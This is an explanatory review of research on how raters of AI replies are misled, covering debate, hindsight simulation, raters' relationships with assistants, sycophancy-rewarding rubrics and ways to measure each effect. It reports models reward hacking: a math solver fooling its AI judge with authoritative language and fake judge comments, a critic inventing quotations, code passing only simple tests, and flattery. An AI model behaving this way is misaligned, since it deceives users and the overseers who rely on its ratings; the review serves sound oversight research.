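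Answer keys are of limited use because most questions don't have one, and a developer hardly needs raters for those that do. Experts with unlimited time can produce a key, but Wen and colleagues consider that too expensive at the scale of training. A model can also learn to exploit an incomplete key. In the programming task, the two simple tests were in effect an answer key with two entries, and the model learned to write programs that passed simple tests and failed the rest.

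A developer with a limited budget for experts therefore has to choose which replies they check. The experiments suggest choosing those where the rater lacks a fact needed to judge the reply. Supplying that fact is often cheaper than hiring an expert. Raters would have caught the shopping assistant if they had seen the product table, and an accountant could attach the rule on home offices to every transcript that mentions a home office.

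Evidence the rater can trust may also help more than argument. Khan and colleagues tested AI judges on debates that contained only quotations from the story, only arguments, or both. Judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, because the side defending the wrong answer could then lie more easily. But the method requires a trusted text to quote from. The researchers acknowledge that without one, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right.

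Collecting more ratings of the same kind is a poor substitute, because averaging removes mistakes that differ from rater to rater, and a persuasive error misleads most raters in the same way. Khan and colleagues saw this with an AI judge. Taking a majority vote of its repeated verdicts raised accuracy by 4 points in debates but lowered it slightly when the judge had heard only one side.

Detectors that read a model's internal activations haven't solved the problem either. One had picked out deliberately planted flaws in a model's code almost perfectly, but when Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on a programming model they had trained themselves, it did little better than guessing.

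### Having a second model argue the other side

If the rater can't find the flaw, another model might. This is the idea behind *debate*, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. A separate rater can use debate without talking to anyone, since judges who only read the debate did as well as those who asked questions.

Three experiments with human judges compare debate with one-sided advice. In each, the single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

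| Experiment | Subject | Accuracy after one-sided advice | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Stories the judge hadn't read | 78% | 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Claims about COVID-19 | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Little-known science and technology | 48.75% | 57.6% |

In the first experiment, people who guessed without help got 60% right, so even one-sided advice was useful, but it wasn't useful in the other two. Judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) were right 61.4% of the time before hearing from a single adviser and 60.0% afterwards, and they tended to become more confident whether or not they were right. Among judges who began with mainstream views on COVID-19, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9%.

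The newest of the three papers, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used Claude Opus 4.5 as adviser and debater. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while one-sided advice left it about the same (51.25% before, 48.75% after). The 41.3% starting figure is so low because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a mistaken belief about the topic. The improvement is real but less impressive than it sounds, because guessing between the two answers would get 50%. The five experiments had 507 judges in total, so each comparison rests on only about a hundred people.

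These comparisons make one-sided advice look worse than it would be from an ordinary assistant, which is wrong much less than half the time. A rater who approved everything from an assistant that was right 95% of the time would be right 95% of the time, and would beat all the debate judges in the table. But her ratings would be useless for training, because they would never separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Debate has to be judged by whether it helps raters separate them.

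A more important difference appears when the models' arguments are selected for persuasiveness. Khan and colleagues had their models draft several arguments and keep the one that looked most persuasive. This made the AI judge less accurate with a single adviser but more accurate with two debaters, because selection helped the debater with the right answer more. Training on ratings also makes a model more persuasive, so over time it should make one-sided ratings less accurate and might make debate ratings more accurate. However, choosing among drafts optimizes for persuasiveness much less strongly than training does.

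*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, August 2026) tested this by training a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model does the judging. In the ordinary set-up, the judge read the solution and decided whether the answer was right. In the debate set-up, it also read a critique of the solution before deciding. One model learned to be both solver and critic. If a fraction r of the judge's votes favoured the solution, the solver earned r and the critic earned 1 − r. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

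In the ordinary set-up, the solver's reward kept rising while its answers got worse. It learned to use authoritative language, to declare problems flawed and to write comments as if they came from the judge. Before a third of the training was over, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the true answers, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy held up after the peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

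In early runs, the critic also learned to write longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. The researchers had to limit their length, which also stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. They had told some critics to say when a solution was correct, but by the end of training these critics rarely did. With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them as real. Letting the solver reply to the critique partly made up for the weaker judge.

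The study also tested having the judge compare two solutions instead of assessing one. The solver learned more quickly to fool the judge. Comparing replies cancels out a user's general goodwill, but not persuasiveness that only one of the replies has.

All of this concerns mathematics with an AI judge. On subjects where no answer is plainly right, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound critique from a merely persuasive one. AI judges may also benefit less from debate than people do. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% in one test, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, a drop that may be due to chance. They and Kenton and colleagues both cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) for the claim that debate without training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at recognising right answers.

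### Rating after the consequences

The other remedy shows the separate rater the outcome the user eventually sees, such as the letter from the tax office. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposed it, in work on the same shopping assistants that the team later studied in *Machine Bullshit*. The paper observes that someone who rates advice immediately is rating a forecast of what will happen if the user follows it, and that the advice itself shapes that forecast. It notes that this is as true of a separate evaluator as of the user.

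Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, adds a step before the rating. A simulated user reads the advice and acts on it, a language model predicts what would happen next, and the evaluator rates the advice after seeing that outcome. In training, the evaluator was also a language model.

The researchers then tested the finished assistants on 200 people. Each person had a shopping requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, questioned an assistant about three products and decided whether to buy one. They rated the assistant immediately, and again after those who bought a product had learned whether it met the requirement.

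| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

A customer scored −1 for buying something unsuitable, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for finding the cheapest suitable product. Customers of the first assistant scored below 0 on average, which is worse than if they had bought nothing. Yet the two assistants had almost the same rating straight after the conversation, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the second.

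Hindsight helps only if the model can't influence the account of what happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a refund is worth +1 to the employee, a demand for repayment is worth −1, and not claiming the deduction is worth 0. An honest answer leads her not to claim, so it scores 0. A confident wrong answer convinces the rater that a refund is 90% likely, and she rates it on that basis:

immediate rating = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = +0.8

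Now a simulator predicts the result of the claim. It receives the employee's circumstances and the fact that she claimed the deduction, but not the assistant's answer. It puts the chance of a refund at 5%:

hindsight rating = 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (−1) = −0.9

Training now favours honesty. But suppose the simulator also reads the conversation, is partly swayed by the confident answer, and estimates a 60% chance of a refund. The rating becomes 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, which is again higher than the honest answer's rating. The model would have persuaded the simulator instead of the rater, and the rater would trust the result more because it looked like a fact. Liang and colleagues therefore say that the simulator's beliefs can be kept independent of the assistant's output, for instance by leaving the conversation out of its prompt.

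With that precaution, the simulator doesn't have to be perfect. If it is wrong about tax law, the assistant can't make the error worse by sounding confident. But the assistant can still be rewarded for steering users towards actions whose results the simulator overestimates. If the simulator wrongly predicted that home-office claims usually succeed, for example, training would reward the assistant for recommending them.

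The method has a similar gap when the user doesn't act. People who bought nothing in the shopping study learned nothing more, so if the assistant had wrongly talked them out of a good purchase, no bad outcome would have counted against it. The method also suits decisions with a clear result that arrives soon. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not handle consequences that unfold over many stages. For advice on whether to leave a marriage, it is hard to say what the simulator should predict.

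A developer could instead wait for real consequences. This avoids the simulator's mistakes but doesn't remove the need for independence. When the letter comes, the employee may well ask the assistant what it means. If the assistant tells her that the tax office made a mistake in her file, she may go on thinking that the original answer was right, and tell the developer so. The developer would do better to get the outcome from the letter than from her.

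## How a relationship can still reach a separate rater

A rater who has never spoken to the model may still like the replies that win users over. If she does, training will make the model better at winning users over, even though separation prevents it from influencing her through a relationship. Training can reinforce the behaviour as long as it shows in the transcript and strangers approve of it.

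In the earlier worked example, strangers rated the rapport-building reply 5.5 and the honest one 6. Suppose instead that they like a friendly tone and rate the rapport-building reply 6.2. It then scores 0.2 higher than the honest reply, whether training credits one message or many, even though the later 1.2-point rise in the user's own ratings still doesn't count.

Separation still helps. If the user did the rating, also gave the friendly reply 6.2, and credit ran across sessions, that reply would lead by 1.4. A separate rater cuts that lead to 0.2. She also limits which kinds of warmth are rewarded. An assistant that sulked whenever a user tried to log off might bring some users back, but a stranger reading the transcript would probably find it creepy and mark it down.

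The remaining 0.2 can matter because attachment can arise as a by-product, as it did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, whose models had not learned from participants' ratings. A developer therefore needs to know whether separate raters favour warm replies. They might do so because of their instructions, their own liking for warmth, their habits as users of AI, or their grading rubric. A relationship can affect ratings more directly when assistants have lasting memory, or when users vote on their own conversations or rate them for pay. Nobody has yet followed a model from separate raters' scores, through training, to users' attachment, so the evidence on each route covers only part of that path.

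### Raters who stand in for the user

Researchers often ask raters to judge as the user would. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) asked crowd workers to take the perspective of the person who wanted a film recommendation. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) had outside annotators assess conversations "as if they were the users".

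*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that suggest how this affects ratings. In one, 804 people each read one of four stories from a web forum where members ask whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel. The researchers chose stories in which the forum blamed the writer but GPT-4o took the writer's side. Participants imagined being the writer, read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong, and rated its quality. In the other, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as justified or as unjustified.

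In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the model again. People who only imagined being in a quarrel thus favored agreement as much as people who discussed their own. Agreement even had a larger effect on people's belief that they were in the right when the quarrel was imaginary, raising it by about 2 points on a seven-point scale, compared with about 1 when the quarrel was their own, perhaps because people have already made up their minds about their own quarrels.

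People who imagine being the user do reward agreement. But Cheng and colleagues had no group that read the replies as outsiders. Such readers might have given agreement the same 9% bonus, so we can't tell how much of it came from the instruction to imagine being the user.

The experiments also had no neutral reply, so the 9% may be a penalty for criticism more than a bonus for flattery. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) supports that reading. Its participants talked with an "objective" assistant, an ordinary one, or one of two sycophantic ones. On average, they rated the objective assistant 3.66 for respect and the most sycophantic one 4.47, but their ratings of the ordinary assistant did not differ significantly from those of the sycophantic ones. The participants were live users, but if separate raters react the same way, training on their scores would make a model less likely to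 correct people without pushing it towards ever more flattery.

*Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a conceptual paper, describes an assistant's flattery as a private mirror that influences the user's self-image with no audience to correct it. A separate rater could be that audience, but a developer who asks her to imagine being the user gives up much of this advantage.

A rater who stands in for the user doesn't reproduce all of the user's reactions, though. In the study by Numaya and colleagues, people chatted with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-70B for about twenty messages. The more similar they felt the system's style was to their own, the more they tended to like the conversation (a correlation of about 0.7). But their ratings of that similarity had no clear relationship to the ratings of three outside annotators. In one example, a user who was about to move house got the reply "That's exciting!"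 and an invitation to talk about it. The user gave the conversation 1 out of 5 for preference, while the annotators' average was 3.67.

*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) examined 33 conversations in which users' ratings differed from outside annotators' by at least two points. The main reason was that users and annotators had different amounts of patience for long or short replies.

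If raters are told to judge as the user would, the model can therefore be rewarded again for fitting whatever the transcript reveals about her, such as which side of a quarrel she is on, but not for fitting tastes that only she knows about. This gives the model an incentive to take users' sides, but much less incentive to learn what charms each of them.

A developer can spot this route by checking whether the instructions ask raters which reply the user would like best. Asking what the user was trying to find out doesn't open the route, and raters need to consider that question, or they will reward good answers to the wrong request. If the instructions are ambiguous, the developer can give the same pairs of replies to a second group and ask them to judge from their own point of view. If the replies that take the user's side win less often with the second group, the original wording favored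 those replies.

### Warmth that works on a reader

Raters who judge only as themselves may still enjoy reading a warm reply to someone else. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four experiments with 556 people. Participants read short accounts of good or bad personal experiences, each followed by one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person. The participants found the AI replies more compassionate and preferred them, even when labels showed which reply came from AI, and even when the human replies came from trained crisis-line volunteers. In the last experiment, this was partly because the AI replies conveyed more understanding, validation and care.

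Strangers evidently notice warmth aimed at another person and can like it. However, Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared AI replies with human ones, not warm AI replies with plain ones. They also asked participants directly about compassion, whereas someone checking tax answers might not care about compassion.

Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, give a more detailed account of what outside readers like. Participants read a conversation between a user and a chatbot that the researchers had set to be agreeable or challenging, then rated the chatbot. Their answers separated sycophancy into three parts:

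- uncritical agreement, meaning that the chatbot supported the user's view and didn't question it;
- obsequiousness, meaning excessive flattery and eagerness to please;
- excitement, meaning that the chatbot seemed enthusiastic about the conversation.

The table gives the correlation of each part with readers' other judgements, in one study with 291 participants and a second with 295.

| | Trust in the chatbot | Quality of its information | Its empathy |
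|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.08, 0.00 | 0.34, 0.34 |
| Obsequiousness | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.27, −0.33 | 0.09, −0.06 |
| Excitement | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.26, 0.26 | 0.45, 0.45 |

Readers thought less of a chatbot that seemed to grovel and more of one that seemed enthusiastic. Because these two parts of sycophancy had opposite effects, sycophancy as a whole had no significant link with information quality in either study. A model trained on such readers' scores would probably learn to drop the visible flattery and keep the enthusiasm. That might make it better than an obvious flatterer at befriending users, who would have less reason to be suspicious.

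These are only correlations, and modest ones. A correlation of 0.26 means that excitement accounts for about 7% of the variation in how readers judged the information. Readers could also have described a chatbot as enthusiastic because its reply had impressed them. The results make it plausible that strangers reward warmth, but to test this, an experiment would have to vary the enthusiasm while holding the information constant.

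Rehani and colleagues suggest that an outsider may notice flattery more readily than the person receiving it, who may think the praise is accurate. They didn't test this, because all their participants were outside readers. In Cheng and colleagues' study, people imagining themselves as the user rated sycophantic replies higher, while Rehani and colleagues' readers on the whole did not. This difference fits the suggestion, but it is only weak evidence because the two teams used different conversations and asked different questions.

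Asking raters a narrower question, such as how helpful the model was, may not close this route. It seemed to work in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, but those participants were using the model themselves, and people who only read transcripts may find it harder to separate helpfulness from friendliness. Müller and colleagues had 117 crowd workers rate 200 conversations on 18 qualities and found a strong *halo effect*, in which a general impression influences every specific judgement. Ratings of accuracy, usefulness and ease of use rose and fell together, as did ratings of satisfaction, trust and willingness to use the system. If a friendly tone improves the general impression, it could also raise the score for accuracy.

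The same study gives some reason to doubt that rapport has much effect on readers, because ratings of rapport were only weakly related to the general impression. But the rapport ratings were unreliable, and noisy ratings tend to correlate weakly with everything. On a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent ratings, the average of about five raters reached 0.69 for satisfaction but only 0.47 for rapport. The conversations were also between two people discussing films, so they did not include a chatbot's behavior meant to make users like it.

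When raters are supposed to judge only the facts, a sign that warmth is influencing them is that they prefer a friendly reply to a plain one containing the same facts. Developers who use AI graders to look for warmth should first check them against people, because the two can differ. In the first of the two studies by Rehani and colleagues, human readers scored the sycophantic chatbot 0.4 points higher on excitement than the challenging one, on a five-point scale. Three AI models rated a larger set of the same kind of conversation, and their scores showed a difference of about 2 points.

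### What raters bring from their own use of AI

A separate rater may also talk to the same assistant outside work, in which case her history, h in the earlier notation, isn't empty. If months of use have made her fond of the assistant or less inclined to check it, she brings those attitudes to her rating.

This creates little training pressure to build a relationship with her. Suppose one user in ten thousand also works as a rater. The rapport-building reply's expected benefit through this channel is then 1.2 / 10,000, or about 0.0001 points, even if training credited all of it to that reply. The more realistic danger is that raters who use similar assistants could all drift toward seeing the assistants' habits as normal good service, and hiring more raters wouldn't average out that shared shift.

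General fondness for AI cancels out in comparisons, as a user's goodwill does. Beliefs about what the model can do may not, since they can favour one reply over the other. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that people judge an action partly by what they expect the system to do next. Their formula resembles the one for reward models:

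P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(α × [S(A) − S(B)])

S is how good the actions look if the system goes on to behave as the rater expects, and α is how reliably she picks the one that looks better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a risky move is worth +1 if the system handles it well and −1 if it doesn't, while a safe move is worth 0. Two raters who have seen exactly the same thing can then prefer different moves. One who thinks the system has a 70% chance of handling the risky move well values it at 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 and prefers it. Another who puts the chance at 40% values it at 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and prefers the safe move.

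Dandekar and colleagues tested the idea with videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first saw the car drive well, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then chose between faster and more cautious driving in 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. People who had seen the crash chose caution more often than people who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the one that saw no video. The analysis used only 46 people per group and only the choices they felt extremely confident about.

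An assistant's confident answer to an obscure tax question is a similarly risky move. A rater who has had good answers from the assistant for months may expect it to be right again, and so prefer the confident answer to a hedged one. This extrapolates from one introductory video about driving to months of conversation. Conversation can change what people believe about AI, as the trial by Kirk and colleagues found for beliefs about consciousness. But none of these experiments tracked people who used an assistant and then rated other people's transcripts, or tested whether repeated exposure to a biased assistant makes raters share its bias.

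There is also a little evidence against this route. Cheng and colleagues recorded how often and how widely their participants used AI. AI use was related to some of the ratings, but it did not significantly change the bonus for sycophantic replies. If regular use taught people to expect agreement, heavy users would probably give a larger bonus. The test isn't decisive, because people choose how much AI to use, and an experiment needs many more participants to detect a difference in an effect between groups than to detect the overall effect.

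Raters' own use of AI could plausibly influence their ratings, though nobody has yet demonstrated this. Developers can easily check for it by asking raters which assistants they use and how often, then comparing how heavy and light users score the same transcripts. A difference wouldn't show that AI use had caused it, but finding no difference would be fairly reassuring if the sample included enough people who rarely use AI.

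Dandekar and colleagues propose telling raters about the model's known limits and periodically showing them its latest behaviour during training. A drawback of the second remedy is that it gives separate raters more contact with the model. Seeing a model's failures is very different from developing a relationship with it, but the developer should choose the examples rather than let raters form their impressions by chatting with the model.

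### Rubrics that reward support

Some developers give raters a rubric, a written list of what earns a high score. A rubric can reward relationship-building even when the rater has no feelings about the reply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, trained models to score well on such rubrics, with a language model as the judge.

The researchers began with 3,602 values that AI assistants had expressed in real conversations, then searched for 20 that were likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus wrote a rubric for each value from a prompt that didn't mention sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric still rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position". The social harmony rubric rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

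For each value, the researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, with a rubric that emphasised the value and another with a rubric that prioritised its opposite. They then tested how often each copy agreed with claims it should have challenged.

| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Emphasised the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Emphasised the opposite | 36.93% |

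The gap between the two kinds of rubric averaged 2.95 percentage points and was in the same direction for all 20 values. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points. The average gap was still growing when training stopped, having risen from 1.66 points after 500 steps to 2.95 after 1,000.

Of the four routes, only this one has been tested in an experiment that included training, so it has the strongest evidence that a judge with no relationship to anyone can make a model more agreeable. The effect was modest. Inappropriate agreement was nearly 38% with the neutral rubric and 2 points higher with the rubrics that emphasised a value. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had also chosen values likely to cause the problem. When they picked 20 values at random, the gap was positive for some and negative for others. They don't claim that their figures show how common or large the effect is in real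 products.

The experiment also didn't test whether human raters would apply the rubrics as literally as the AI judge did. A person might ignore "avoid contentious corrections" when a user is about to take the wrong dose of a medicine. But even a vaguer rubric that just asks for empathy could cause trouble with human raters, because the readers studied by Rehani and colleagues tended to see more empathy in chatbots that agreed uncritically. The Meta experiment also didn't test whether agreement leads to attachment. It measured whether models agreed with false or doubtful claims, and nobody talked to the trained models long enough to become attached to them.

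This is the easiest of the four routes to check before collecting any ratings. The developer can search the rubric for words such as "supportive", "validating" and "respectful", and check whether the rubric explains what a supportive reply does when the user is wrong. If it doesn't, the developer can write two replies to the employee who asked about her home office, one that warmly tells her to claim the deduction and one that kindly tells her she can't. The developer can then score both using only the rubric. If the first reply scores higher, the rubric needs a line stating that correcting a mistake counts as support.

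## Measuring each kind of influence in a set of ratings

A developer may know that raters like a certain kind of reply without knowing why, or how much they would still like it if they had not been in the conversation. One way to find out is to have four groups of people rate the same replies:

- long-term users, who ask a question of their own after months with the assistant;
- new users, who ask the same question the first time they use it;
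- strangers, who only read the transcript;
- strangers who read the transcript with an answer key beside them.

Each group differs from the next in one main respect, so the gap between their average ratings estimates how much that respect matters.

### Setting up the four groups

Suppose the developer recruits people who want to know whether they can deduct a home office, and randomly assigns half of them to use the assistant regularly for several months. On the day of the test, everyone types the question, and the assistant returns a reply that the developer prepared in advance. Some replies are correct and others are smooth but wrong. The developer prepares them because a live assistant might write something different for a user it has notes on, which would make it hard to tell whether a difference in ratings came from a change in the user or a change in the reply.

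The strangers should be the same sort of people as the askers. If the test covers several questions, a new user who asked about pensions can act as a stranger to the transcript about home offices. The answer key gives the tax rule, its source and the reason it applies. (Anyone who receives a wrong answer needs the right one straight after rating it, before she files her taxes.)

Here are some invented averages on a ten-point scale.

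| Who rates | Smooth but wrong replies | Correct replies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term users | 8.1 | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| New users | 7.6 | 8.1 | 0.5 |
| Strangers | 6.9 | 7.5 | 0.6 |
| Strangers with the key | 4.2 | 8.2 | 4.0 |

For the wrong replies, the relationship adds 0.5 points (8.1 − 7.6), being the person who asked adds 0.7 (7.6 − 6.9), and content that misleads any uninformed reader adds 2.7 (6.9 − 4.2). Replacing long-term users with strangers removes 1.2 of the total 3.9 points, or about 31%, and leaves the other 2.7.

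Even the 1.2-point drop overstates how much separation helps, because correct replies also lose a full point, and a lift that both replies share cancels out when they are compared. Long-term users score correct replies 0.4 points above wrong ones. Using strangers raises that difference only to 0.6, while the key raises it to 4.0.

The correct replies also show whether the key makes people stricter in general. If strangers with the key had marked down the correct replies too, part of the 2.7 would reflect a harsher standard. The 2.7 could also be too low, because a rater who knows that an answer is wrong may still give it some credit for its confident tone.

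### What can go wrong with the subtraction

The 0.5 difference measures the effect of the relationship only if the developer assigned the months of contact at random, because people who dislike an assistant tend to leave. Suppose half of all new users would rate the wrong reply 8.1 and the other half 7.1, for an average of 7.6. If the lower-rating half stops using the assistant within a few weeks, the remaining users will average 8.1 after six months. Comparing them with new users would then produce the same 0.5 difference even if the relationship had no effect.

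Random assignment solves this only if the developer also collects ratings from people who stopped using the assistant early. Including their ratings dilutes the estimate, because some people counted as long-term users had little contact with the assistant. Paying people to continue reduces the problem but has the drawback already described for the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

The 0.7-point gap for being the asker is harder to interpret because it can combine influence with better information. The asker may like the reply because it flatters her or because she wants the deduction, but she may also know what she needed. If she wanted a yes or no before a meeting, a short reply suits her, while a stranger might find it curt. Her knowledge can also lower her rating, as in the payslip example, so the 0.7 could be 1.0 points of influence minus 0.3 points due to her better information.

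To separate these, the developer can have each asker write down what she needs and any relevant facts before she sees the reply. Half of the strangers then read this note with the transcript. If they give the wrong replies an average of 7.2, and the strangers without the note give them 6.9, about 0.3 of the gap came from information that the second group lacked. The note should leave out the asker's hopes and opinions, since those could encourage the strangers to take her side.

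Tailoring needs its own test because a prepared reply can't fit each asker closely. The developer can write replies for particular askers, keep the facts the same, and give half of the askers a reply written for someone else. If the askers who get the replies written for them give higher ratings, the fit explains the difference.

Subtraction also assumes that the effects add up. If they do, long-term users with the answer key should rate the wrong replies 5.4 (4.2 + 0.5 + 0.7). Suppose they rate them 4.3 instead. Knowing the answer has then removed nearly all of the increase in ratings that came from the relationship and from being the asker, perhaps because both made people less likely to check. The total is still 3.9 points, but if the developer supplies the key first, it removes 3.8 and separation then removes only 0.1, compared with 1.2 when raters have no key. A developer that plans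 to supply keys should therefore test this fifth group.

Finally, detecting small gaps requires large groups. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points and each person rates one reply, a developer needs about 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.5 points, about 130 for a gap of 0.7, and fewer than 10 for a gap of 2.7. Measuring the relationship effect takes the most people, as well as months of waiting. A developer with little time or money should start with the two groups of strangers, whose ratings can show within days whether content is the larger problem.

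### When users and strangers rate the same conversations

No study cited here has used all four groups, but several have compared participants' ratings of a conversation with those of outside readers. (The preference datasets discussed earlier can't make this comparison, because the people choosing between replies had mostly taken part in the conversations.)

*Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) used 1,920 conversations with four chatbots that are older and much weaker than current assistants. Participants had acted out an assigned emotional situation over six turns, then rated the chatbot. The researchers paid three outside readers to rate each conversation. The participants' ratings of individual conversations correlated with the readers' ratings at only 0.32.

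That figure may partly reflect disagreement among the strangers, not only a difference between what strangers and users value. The strangers barely agreed with each other, with agreement ranging from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for the overall rating, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. If the researchers averaged the three strangers' ratings, agreement this low would limit the correlation with users to roughly 0.5, even if everyone were judging the same thing. GPT-4, reading the same conversations with detailed instructions, reached 0.58. So the transcripts contained more information about how users had reacted than the human readers picked up, and not all of the loss came from their being strangers.

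The readers did better at judging whole systems. Their average ratings for each system correlated at 0.97 with the participants' averages. But the correlation between the two rankings was 0.61 and not statistically significant, which suggests that large differences between a few chatbots produced much of the 0.97. The participants' ratings also differed significantly between happy and unhappy situations, a pattern a developer might care about, but the readers' ratings did not.

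Numaya and colleagues found similarly weak agreement between users and outsiders when the conversations were with newer models. For 50 conversations about emotional experiences, the correlation between the two groups' preference ratings was 0.14, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few conversations. For 46 conversations about factual topics, it was 0.35. In one example, a user who had described preparing her tax documents rated the system's style as unlike her own (2 out of 5), but outsiders rated the styles as similar (4.33). The researchers suggest that she had gradually adapted to the system's casual tone. A reader who saw the similarity at the end might not notice that she was the one who had adapted.

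To use such comparisons, a developer needs several strangers for each conversation. Müller and colleagues estimated the reliability of a single outside rating at 0.30 for satisfaction and 0.15 for rapport. If ρ is the reliability of one rating, the reliability of the average of k ratings is

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

By this formula, a reliability of 0.8 requires about 10 raters for satisfaction and about 23 for rapport. Some raters were also consistently stricter than others, enough that exact agreement on most qualities was close to zero until the researchers corrected for it. A user's 8 and a stranger's 6 may therefore mean the same thing. Having everyone rate the same few transcripts would show how strict each person is.

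Ratings are still noisy when raters choose between two conversations. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two annotators read each of 175 pairs of conversations and chose the system they thought the user would find more satisfying, or called it a tie. They agreed 47.4% of the time. With ties excluded, they agreed 65.1% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had guessed.

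### What strangers miss

There is a strong case for treating users' own ratings as the better measure. A person who asks an assistant for help usually knows more than anyone else about what she wants. If a reply was meant to help her understand a diagnosis, the developer wants to know whether she understood it, and a stranger can't judge that better than she can. On this view, a stranger who gives the reply a lower rating may just be guessing, because he wasn't part of the conversation.

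*PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests AI agents that operate a web browser, supports the point that knowing the user's goal helps a rater. A language model played the user and rated the results against a full description of what the user needed. Two human annotators and a separate AI judge rated the same results from outside the conversation. The simulated user's ratings separated successes from failures better than the outside ratings did. But a simulated user has no feelings to flatter and no attachment built up over months, so the result shows the value of knowing the goal, not of being a real user. A developer could give an outside rater that knowledge in a written note.

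Other parts of a participant's experience are harder to judge from a transcript. In *Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?*, Cho, Liu and colleagues (2023) had people play the author of a controversial Reddit comment while a chatbot tried to moderate them. The participants then rated whether the chatbot's comments had been fair and specific, and whether it had made them more cooperative and respectful. Four other people read each conversation and answered the same questions. For the chatbots based on GPT-4, the readers' scores were similar to the participants' for fairness and specificity, but significantly lower for whether the chatbot had made the participant more cooperative and respectful.

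The researchers conclude that people's messages don't fully reveal how much a conversation has influenced them. The participants were acting and may have exaggerated the effect, so this is modest evidence. If the finding holds for assistants, it is a problem for anyone relying on strangers to notice influence, because a separate rater may be less open to the influence but also less able to see that it happened.

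Outsiders also have trouble identifying feelings. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions people assigned to their own posts with outsiders' labels. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance, depending on the emotion and the annotators. On average across the emotions, human outsiders found only 24% to 29% of the cases the writers had labelled. The study used posts rather than conversations with an assistant, but a rater judging whether a reply comforted somebody has a similar task.

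Users also know how much work a reply saved them. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), people corrected summaries written by four language models, three of them versions of GPT-3 and all far behind today's models. Users rated the summaries from one version, TextDavinci, the most helpful, at 4.20 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for a smaller version, TextBabbage, and they changed fewer words in TextDavinci's. Yet outside evaluators judged 89% of TextBabbage's summaries consistent with the source document and only 65% of TextDavinci's. TextBabbage copied much longer passages from the source, which helps with consistency but may leave more for an editor to do. Both groups could be right, because the evaluators judged accuracy and the users judged how useful each summary was as a first draft.

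### Ratings compared with results

A user who knows what she needs may still be unable to tell whether she got it. Lee and colleagues also had 350 people solve crosswords with one of the same four models. Users rated TextDavinci significantly more helpful than the other models on all five puzzles, but its users got significantly more letters right on only one puzzle and did worse on another. The researchers suspect that it gave wrong answers fluently and confidently, though a crossword could have made those answers easier to catch, since the letters have to fit.

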